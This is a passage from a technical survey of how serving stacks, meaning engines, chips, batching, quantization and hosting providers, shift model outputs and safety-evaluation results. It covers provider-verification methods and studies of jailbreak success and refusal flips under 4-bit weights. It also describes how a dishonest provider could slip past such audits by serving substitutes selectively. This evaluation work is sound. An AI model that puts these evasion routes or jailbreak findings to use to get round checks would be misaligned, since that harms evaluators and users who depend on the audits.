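| One chip instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit calculation | 4.45% | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| FP8 version of the model | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| FP8 for the cache and attention | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |

At these rates, a rerun would flip the results on about 13 of 1,000 prompts and a new engine or chip about 24 to 28, so 60 flips would suggest a larger change, such as quantization. The rates come from school-type and reasoning benchmarks, so a team should measure its own on the safety prompts it uses.

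The last two rows have nearly the same share of flips, but only one of the two changes lowered accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is a poor way to decide whether a model has got worse. That is right for average quality, but in a safety evaluation flips can matter even when they balance out, so a person should read the replies that flipped, at least those that moved towards compliance.

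Opposite flips may also come from different kinds of request. Suppose 25 of the 30 new compliant replies concern malware, and only 5 malware requests flipped towards refusal. That 25-to-5 split has a probability of about 0.00016. If the team searched ten categories to find this split, it should multiply the probability by ten. The result, 0.0016, is still strong evidence.

Kübler and colleagues have a test for this situation. It takes the benchmark with the clearest drop and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop that clear in at least one benchmark. For the model with 8-bit weights in the table, this test gave a probability of 0.014, while the test over all questions did not detect a drop. Their third test combines the results of separate benchmarks. Running all three tests and accepting an alarm from any of them raises the risk of a false alarm, to at most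 15% if each test's risk is limited to 5%.

These tests can also find bugs in an engine. Llama 3.3 70B with 4-bit weights scored 17.70% on vLLM, while the original model scored 57.15%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the same 4-bit model in transformers, which suggests a bug in vLLM rather than damage from quantization.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose verdict never flips across repeated runs of the unmodified model. In ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, 5,604 of a benchmark's 12,032 questions had the same verdict every time. Dropping such questions kept 86 to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of quantization. The shortened test can detect a change, but its average score can't be interpreted on its own.

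Two stacks may differ even if a test finds no statistically significant difference. With 30 flips each way, the 95% confidence interval for the change in refusals is about 1.5 percentage points on either side of zero. Kaplan treats two conditions as equivalent only if the 90% interval lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance. Here that interval is ±1.3 points, so the stacks would pass with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1. The size of the test limits how strict a margin a team can use.

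### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate stack bugs, introduced between August 5 and 26, that lowered the quality of Claude's answers for several weeks. The company's evaluations did not reveal them. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

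The earliest was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

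On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected how the next token was chosen. Before drawing a token at random, Claude's software keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, usually 99% or 99.9%. This requires ranking tokens whose probabilities are spread over many chips. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and had added a workaround.

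The cause was mixed precision. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, and Google's compiler, XLA, may keep some intermediate results in FP32 to save time. The `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting permits this and is on by default. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable used different numbers. C compilers are similarly allowed to compute in a wider format than that of the variables.

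As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose one step finds that the highest score is 20.04 in FP32, and the next step keeps every token that scores at least that high. If the second step reads the scores in BF16, which rounds 20.04 to 20.0, even the highest-scoring token falls below the threshold and the program drops it.

On August 26 Anthropic deployed new code that dealt with the precision mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the highest-scoring tokens. Approximate top-k allows some errors among the least probable candidates, where they should do little harm. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong candidates, and the most probable token could be missing.

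Anthropic's test program for the bug gave correct results on a CPU. On TPUs, the result depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. In C's terms, the excess precision was documented behaviour that Anthropic's code had not allowed for, while the wrong candidates came from a compiler bug.

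Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs as resolved on September 9, but three days later added that one of them had also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

Before deploying changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and released to a small group first. None of these checks revealed the three bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token might not change the answer a benchmark scores. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' reports look contradictory, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When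 complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which no longer reduced speed as much as it once had, and moved some more operations to FP32. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on production servers and to build better tools for investigating complaints.

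InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely on more evaluations instead. His criticism is fair for the top-k bug, because a test can check that the highest-scoring token is always among the candidates without a second stack or a benchmark. The test would have to run on TPUs, with the real service's batch sizes and surrounding operations, or it could easily have missed this bug. Comparing two correctly configured stacks would not have helped with the routing error, because the requests were going to a third stack.

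## Checking a hosted model whose stack you cannot inspect

An evaluator who tests a model through a company's API controls only the request, and the company can change the rest of the stack at any time. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a hosted open-weight model as a provider-specific service that varies over time, with its own context limit, speed and reliability.

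A response always contains text and usually the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply. Some services add the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and some return a system fingerprint, a short code for the provider's current software configuration. If the code changes during an evaluation, the evaluator should treat the results from before and after the change as coming from different stacks. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that the stack stayed the same, because the provider decides which changes alter the code.

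An evaluator can start with the settings, which take only a few requests to check, and then compare benchmark scores with the developer's. A statistical test on the text can reveal differences that don't show up in the scores. The results apply only to the day of the test, so the evaluator has to repeat these checks.

### Probing the settings

The prompt's token count is again the easiest clue to get. If the public chat template gives 212 tokens locally and the service reports 236, the service has probably added 24 tokens, perhaps a default system prompt.

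An evaluator can infer other settings from the model's behaviour. Ten requests for a short story should produce ten different stories at temperature 1, and mostly the same opening at temperature 0. If long replies always stop at the same length, however high the requested limit, the provider has its own limit. To check the reasoning setting, the evaluator can send the same problems at medium and high effort and compare the number of reasoning tokens.

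The reasoning check would have caught a fault in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, ran the 2025 AIME mathematics problems 32 times on each of several providers, with reasoning effort set to high. The table gives the median scores from Willison (2025), *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, as published on August 15 and as updated five days later.

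| Provider | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |

AIME has 30 questions, so Azure's median was 24 right answers, compared with 28 for the leading providers. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an older version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and handled every request at medium effort. Customers who asked for high effort got normal-looking replies and no error. Microsoft fixed the fault within days. CompactifAI's low score is easier to explain, because the company sells heavily compressed models.

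Willison wished for a conformance suite, a published set of test cases that any provider could run. C compiler makers have had these for decades, but a suite is harder to build for models whose output varies even at temperature 0. OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the model's code repository. The test checks, for example, whether a provider has implemented the tool-calling template correctly.

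### Comparing scores with the developer's

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, has gone further than most developers in checking how others run its weights. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an early version of this check, a benchmark of tool calls, which are a model's requests for a program to do something such as run a search. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which some vendors' tool calling was only 61 to 72% similar to the reference.

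In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of tests with its model Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had often reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot set its own API to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p (the cut-off on the combined probability of candidate tokens) of 0.95 in thinking mode. Moonshot then found a stark difference between its API and a third party's on another benchmark, and learned from further testing that such differences were widespread.

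The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks. A provider must pass the first before going on to the others.

| Check | What it tests | Faults it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the API enforces the required settings | Wrong or ignored sampling parameters |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
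| AIME 2025 | Long mathematical reasoning | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls a tool, and whether the call has the right format | Tool errors that would add up over a long task |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures in the agent system as a whole |

The tool-call check measures agreement with Moonshot's API by an F1 score:

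F1 = 2 × (calls both make) / (vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls).

Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool on 100 prompts and a vendor's API calls one on 90, with 80 prompts in common. The F1 score is 160/190, or 0.84. Comparing only the totals, 90 and 100, would make the two look more alike.

Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run the full set one test after another on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. Anyone can run five of the six checks, but the company has not released its SWE-Bench version, which depends on a separate test environment. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of vendors, but its announcement gives scores only for its own API: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 (averaged over 32 runs) and 78.8 on MMMU Pro. An evaluator can use these scores as targets, with the temperature, top-p and length limits listed beside them. None of the six checks measures whether the model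 refuses harmful requests.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began an independent comparison of providers called the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The company runs each model's official weights on its own machines, publishes the commands it used, and gives each provider's score as a percentage of that reference. The index gives equal weight to three areas: tool calling, scientific reasoning and finding information in long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* specifies testing each endpoint with the highest reasoning mode, output limit and context window it supports, so a low score can reflect a limit the provider imposes.

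A year after the first comparison, providers of gpt-oss-120b still differed. Some scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. That is 59% of the reference's score, but a provider that matched the reference in the other two areas would still have an overall index of 86%. An evaluator who tests agents should therefore look at the score for each area. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers for the model.

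Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, meaning their results fell within its 95% confidence interval. Some providers of GLM-5.2 cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on scientific questions. The lowest-scoring providers of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, so token counts are worth comparing even without a benchmark's answers.

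### Model Equality Testing

Two services can have the same score and still produce different text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) shows how to test, from text alone, whether an endpoint's replies come from the same probability distribution as those of a reference, such as the published weights run on the evaluator's own machine.

The evaluator first chooses some prompts (for example, 25) and collects about ten replies to each from both the endpoint and the reference, at the same temperature. Greedy decoding would be a poor choice because most users sample at random.

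A kernel in the statistical sense, unrelated to the small programs on a graphics processor, then measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues use a simple one, based on the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which the replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines these counts into a distance between the two sets of replies:

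MMD = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the endpoint) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If both sets come from the same distribution, two replies from different sets are as similar on average as two from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose each side gives two replies of four words:

| Source | Replies |
|---|---|
| Reference | "the cat sat down", "the cat lay down" |
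| Endpoint | "a dog sat down", "a dog lay down" |

The two reference replies match each other in three positions, and so do the two endpoint replies. A reference reply and an endpoint reply match in one or two positions, 1.5 on average, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

A permutation test shows whether 3 is unusually large. It mixes all the replies, divides them again at random and recalculates the MMD. If the source of a reply makes no difference, the original division should be no more likely than any other to give the highest value. These four replies can form two pairs in three ways, which give values of 3, 0 and −3. The original division gives the highest, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is too high to be evidence of a difference. With 250 replies on each side, there are enough possible divisions for a real difference to produce a small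 p-value.

In simulations with about ten replies per prompt and the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognise it later. The test was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32.

The test also loses power when the API doesn't return separate tokens and the evaluator has to compare characters instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version always detected 4-bit quantization, but it detected the watermark only 32% of the time and 8-bit quantization 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It detected every substitution of a model from another family and about three-quarters of those between closely related Llama models. An endpoint that passes is therefore probably not running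 an unrelated model, but it may well be running an 8-bit version of the right one.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the character version to 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. Each test cost at most a dollar. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the FP16 version, and eleven did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Amazon's failed many, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together AI's passed them all. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and they say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

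Some of the differences were large. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the official weights was 0.03, about as large as the MMD between those weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But a large MMD does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. On a programming benchmark, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two models can fail the same task in different ways.

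The count of 11 in 31 comes from services tested more than two years ago, and providers have since changed their models and software. The method is still useful because evaluators can apply it to their own prompts. Coding and chat prompts revealed more differences than passages from Wikipedia, so a safety team should include requests from its own evaluation in the test.

### Routing services

Routers, which spread requests over several providers, add another source of variation. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured the effect on a routine task in social science. They used OpenRouter to have eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0. The requests went to 33 providers.

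Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label on all 100 requests. This is a strict measure, because a sentence with a 1% chance of getting a different label on each request has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting the same label all 100 times. Even so, a researcher who classified each sentence once could not have known which labels would change if the request were repeated. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task gave identical labels at temperature 0.

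Choosing one provider removes only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers. Higton and colleagues recommend saving the raw responses and all available metadata.

Naming a provider and turning off fallback are still worthwhile. Fallback sends a request to another provider when the chosen one fails. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, takes both precautions when it collects reference answers through OpenRouter.

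A dispute about the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 shows what can happen when the named provider has a faulty setup. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, reported that R1 often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into its written reasoning. This would matter for safety, because developers hope to detect bad intentions by reading that reasoning. R1's average illegibility score was 4.30 (higher is less legible). The requests had gone through OpenRouter to a provider called Targon.

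In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another provider, Novita. The average score fell to about 2.3, and no reply scored above 5. Both providers apparently used FP8, so the labelled number format doesn't explain the difference. Novita's version also gave fewer wrong answers (28.8%, compared with 40.3% for Targon's), which suggests that Targon's setup was faulty. The original paper's author accepted the criticism and wrote that he should have compared the providers' accuracy first instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

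### Monitoring an endpoint over time

Running a full benchmark every day would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one for services that return log-probabilities. It repeatedly requests a single output token and tests whether the average log-probability of each candidate token has changed, using averages because the values vary slightly between requests. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a very small change to the weights, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

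Many services return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts where the model's first token varies at temperature 0 because the top candidates are nearly tied. These prompts help detect changes because even a small change to the model alters how often each token is chosen.

The researchers found such prompts for 53 endpoints and sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The other changes could include new models, kernels or settings.

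Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year at the endpoints' average prices. A safety team could therefore monitor an endpoint throughout an evaluation and for as long as the team relies on the result. If the signal changes, the team can repeat the more expensive tests.

### Checking individual tokens with Token-DiFR

Many engines, including SGLang in its deterministic mode, sample by adding random noise to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total. An evaluator who has the model's weights and knows the seed and sampling code can reproduce this noise and predict each token with near certainty, rather than only compare distributions. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR.

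The evaluator feeds the provider's finished reply to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass. At each position, the evaluator works out which token v the trusted copy would have chosen and compares it with the provider's token c:

δ = (z_v + T × g_v) − (z_c + T × g_c).

Here z is a token's logit, g its noise and T the temperature. If both chose the same token, δ is 0. If the totals were 20.1 and 19.9, δ is 0.2, which rounding can easily explain. A gap of 5 is much harder to explain. A single gap is weak evidence, so the method limits extreme values and averages over many tokens.

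In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had the right configuration. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty configuration gets a higher score than one from a correct configuration. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Qwen3 30B when the correct configurations included different chips:

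| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

An evaluator who wants few false accusations needs more tokens. With false alarms limited to at most 1%, the score for the FP8 cache was 0.72 with 1,000 tokens and 1.00 with 10,000. At that limit, the method couldn't detect the small temperature change at all. The average log-probability of the provider's tokens, a simpler measure, could detect it, but a dishonest provider can defeat that measure by running a cheaper model and adjusting its temperature until the average matches.

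These error rates depend on which configurations count as correct. For Qwen3 30B, replies from the transformers library had an average gap of 0.06 from the vLLM reference, larger than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM. The main results for this model exclude transformers from the correct configurations. With vLLM as the only reference, an honest provider running transformers could look worse than one that had secretly compressed the weights.

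At temperature 0 the noise has no effect, so the method works without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's score fell between the scores of the researchers' BF16 version and their version with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-BF16 service Groq advertises. Silicon Flow's score was close to an FP8 model's, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers read the replies and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap.

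### TOPLOC and other checks that need the provider's help

A provider can also supply evidence of which model it runs by recording activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between the model's layers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider records the 128 largest activations from the last layer before the logits for every 32 new tokens. The method uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them less than small ones.

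The provider stores the 128 largest activations and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through them. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for all the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over 32 tokens. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares its largest activations with the stored ones. It rejects the reply if the exponents of more than 38 of the 128 differ, or if the fraction bits are too far apart where the exponents match.

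Unmodified runs on different chips and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden system prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. With these thresholds, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no missed changes in their tests. The method also distinguished BF16 from FP32, but the margin between BF16 and FP8 was small. The researchers did not test compressed caches.

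TOPLOC has a more basic weakness. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run the text once through the large model, and submit the large model's activations. These would match perfectly even though the large model did not generate the reply. Token-DiFR closes this gap because it checks the choice of each token.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations with a random projection known to both sides. It detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3 30B from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it checks the calculation but not how the tokens were chosen.

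Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but they are still far too slow. At the speed Ong and colleagues cite for one such system, proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days.

### Selective treatment and unknown causes

These tests cover only the requests the evaluator sent. A provider could serve the full model at temperature 0, where outsiders tend to test, and a cheaper one at other temperatures. It could also serve the full model only when it recognises a well-known benchmark question or the evaluator's account. Sending checks from ordinary accounts, mixed with normal-looking requests, makes them harder to recognise. Checking seeded replies at normal temperatures removes the advantage of treating temperature 0 differently, but the provider has to support seeds and disclose its sampling code.

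A dishonest provider may also replace the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and writes the endpoint's distribution as

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the advertised model's distribution, R the substitute's and ε the share of requests that the substitute answers. If ε is 5%, a test of 20 requests has a 36% chance of never meeting the substitute. Even a larger test may miss it, because the genuine replies dominate the average.

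*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties, system prompts and engines, usually without documenting them, so a comparison with a single reference can mistake a legitimate choice for fraud. Fraud-detection methods are therefore designed to ignore such choices, but a safety evaluator has to consider them because a different system prompt may change what the model refuses. Even if an audit confirms that the weights are as advertised, the model's evaluation results may not apply to the hosted service.

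Only the developer can use Token-DiFR and TOPLOC on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because both methods require running the model's weights. Outsiders can still use Model Equality Testing to compare samples taken from the same API at different times, or samples from the developer's API and a cloud company's version of the same model. Either comparison can show that the two differ, but not which of them, if either, matches the stack the developer tested.

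When a test finds a difference, the evaluator has to look for the cause separately. With open weights, this means changing the local reference one setting at a time until it matches the endpoint. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, the obvious next step was to give the reference the older template and system prompt and measure the gap again. Karvonen and colleagues didn't do this, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the prompt and how much from the arithmetic.

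## Evidence on whether safety results change with the stack

Most comparisons so far have used questions about mathematics, science or programming. Researchers have studied refusals much less, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In these studies, changing the batch altered few refusals, while using 4-bit weights sometimes altered many.

The direction in which verdicts flip matters as much as how many flip. Noise flips verdicts both ways, so the refusal rate stays about the same. A systematic change flips more verdicts one way than the other, which shifts the refusal rate, and adding more prompts doesn't remove the shift.

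### Jailbreaks on six engines

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Pape and colleagues included the jailbreak test JailbreakBench in their engine comparison. They ran two models with greedy decoding and twelve seeds, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
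|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 47.1% | 51.8% |

JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, so the DeepSeek model's 8.9-point gap between Ollama and vLLM is about nine requests. Llama complied with about two requests on every engine. A large increase on any engine would have been easy to see, so the result is reassuring for Llama.

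Ollama's defaults are a likely cause of the lowest figure, because its repetition penalty and its extra beginning-of-sequence token had both lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by many points. LMDeploy added the same token for this model and still scored about the same as SGLang, so the penalty is the more likely cause. But Pape and colleagues didn't report the jailbreak test with either default corrected, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the penalty is responsible, it made the model look safer while making it worse at mathematics. A team that tested only on Ollama would have underestimated how often these attacks work on vLLM.

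Without Ollama, SGLang and vLLM still differ by 4.7 points. Neither engine has a known fault in its defaults for this model, so the cause is probably differences in arithmetic. The gap is only weak evidence that vLLM makes the model less safe. Averaging over twelve seeds shows the gap recurs on these 100 requests, but it might not appear on another 100. Even if five requests changed outcome in one direction and none in the other, a two-sided McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06.

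The strength of the evidence for the nine-request gap depends on how many flips cancelled out, which the published averages don't show. Nine flips against none would give a p-value of 0.004, but 15 against 6 would give 0.08. The attack rates also varied slightly between seeds, even on engines whose GSM8K score never changed. The judge may have caused this variation, since it runs on OpenAI's servers, on a separate stack.

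### Four studies of batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies of whether refusals depend on the batch, all run at temperature 0.

The initial study tested three small models on safety prompts, such as harmful requests and questions that test for bias, and on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Batches ranged from 1 to 32 requests. When the batch size changed, an automatic scorer's label changed in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of the other cases. This seemed to show that batching affects safety more than ability.

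A reviewer then read 63 of the answers whose labels had changed and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. Many of the others were scoring errors, for instance when a model reworded its refusal and the scorer no longer detected it. Correcting for this lowers the rate to about 0.16%, or one case in 600. This is close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, so most of the apparent difference probably came from the scorer.

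A larger study with 15 models and 127,224 records supports that reading. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as other labels, so refusals were not generally more fragile. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 2.39%. A model's type of alignment training did not predict its rate, though 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The best predictor was how often batching changed the model's text, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does. Of the safety labels that changed, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. The scoring was automated here too, so the true rates may well be lower.

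Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, using five mixes in vLLM with eight requests per batch. Kadadekar detected no overall effect, but the test could detect only changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more, roughly 30 times the corrected rate from the three-model study. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

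There were few flips in this study, but 28 of the 31 were towards unsafe answers. If the flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split like this would occur by chance less than once in 400,000 tries. But they come from three test conditions with about ten flips each, and the same prompts may have flipped in all three. In that case the evidence is closer to nine of ten flips being towards unsafe answers, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Flips in the 15-model study went mostly the other way, so the direction here may be specific to these models or prompts.

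In the remaining study, Kadadekar looked for the cause by taking 55 cases whose labels had changed in the three-model study and rerunning them on an H100 chip. 22 of the labels flipped with vLLM's standard kernels, but no labels or texts changed with batch-invariant kernels. The 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how common flips are, because the cases were chosen for having flipped before. The result does show that these flips came from arithmetic that depends on the batch, and that an operator can prevent them.

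The studies tested only models with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights, and the 0.16% figure depends on one person's reading of 63 answers. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to very large models, servers that divide a model among many chips, or random sampling.

### 4-bit weights in three chat models

People who run models on phones and laptops mostly use 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared such copies of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with the BF16 originals. All the main tests used greedy decoding.

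In one test, the model's reply to a harmful request already began with eight tokens of a compliant answer, and Kaya measured how often the model went on to give harmful content. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and began the reply itself.

The 8-bit copies served as a control because they predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. With the prefilled start, their verdicts differed from the originals' on 3.0 to 10.1% of the 562 requests, depending on the model. But the share of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The verdict on a single request near the boundary is therefore unstable even without a systematic change.

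The 4-bit copies produced two systematic changes, in opposite directions:

- With the prefilled start, Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful content on 24.2% of requests instead of 18.0%. Of the changed verdicts, 68 were towards harm and 33 away from it.
- On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% instead of 45.0%. Here 54 verdicts changed towards refusal and 13 towards compliance.

Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

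These figures come from a judge model. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the prefilled test by hand, without knowing which copy had written them, and estimated Qwen2.5's increase at 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The judge had missed many harmful replies, apparently because the 128-token limit cut them off just as the model began to comply, so the measured size of the safety problem depended on where the engine stopped.

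### Whether any rounding error would do the same

Kaya then tested whether the direction of these changes depended on the particular rounding error. If W is a matrix of original weights and Q(W) its quantized version, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W.

Kaya built models with the weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the error in the 4-bit model. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, 0.5 halves the error, and −1 reverses its sign. Six further models used errors of the same size, made by shuffling E or substituting random noise. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points, and the results under a = 1 are for the actual 4-bit copy.

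| Test | a = −1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 | Average of six random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prefilled start, harmful replies | −3.0 | +2.7 | +6.2 | +10.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks, compliance | +3.7 | −5.8 | −10.3 | −17.8 | −1.1 |

Larger errors had larger effects, and reversing an error reversed the direction of its effect. The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, but individual errors changed Llama's compliance by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A fixed error in the weights can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the details of the error. Rounding that depends on the batch changes from one request to the next, but an error in the weights is the same for every request, so its effect doesn't average out.

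Neither the number of bits nor a standard quality check predicted which copies would change. Halving Llama's rounding error barely changed how well the model predicted text, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded weights, reproduced the change in Qwen2.5 but not the one in Llama. llama.cpp's popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect on either model.

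### Other measurements of quantization

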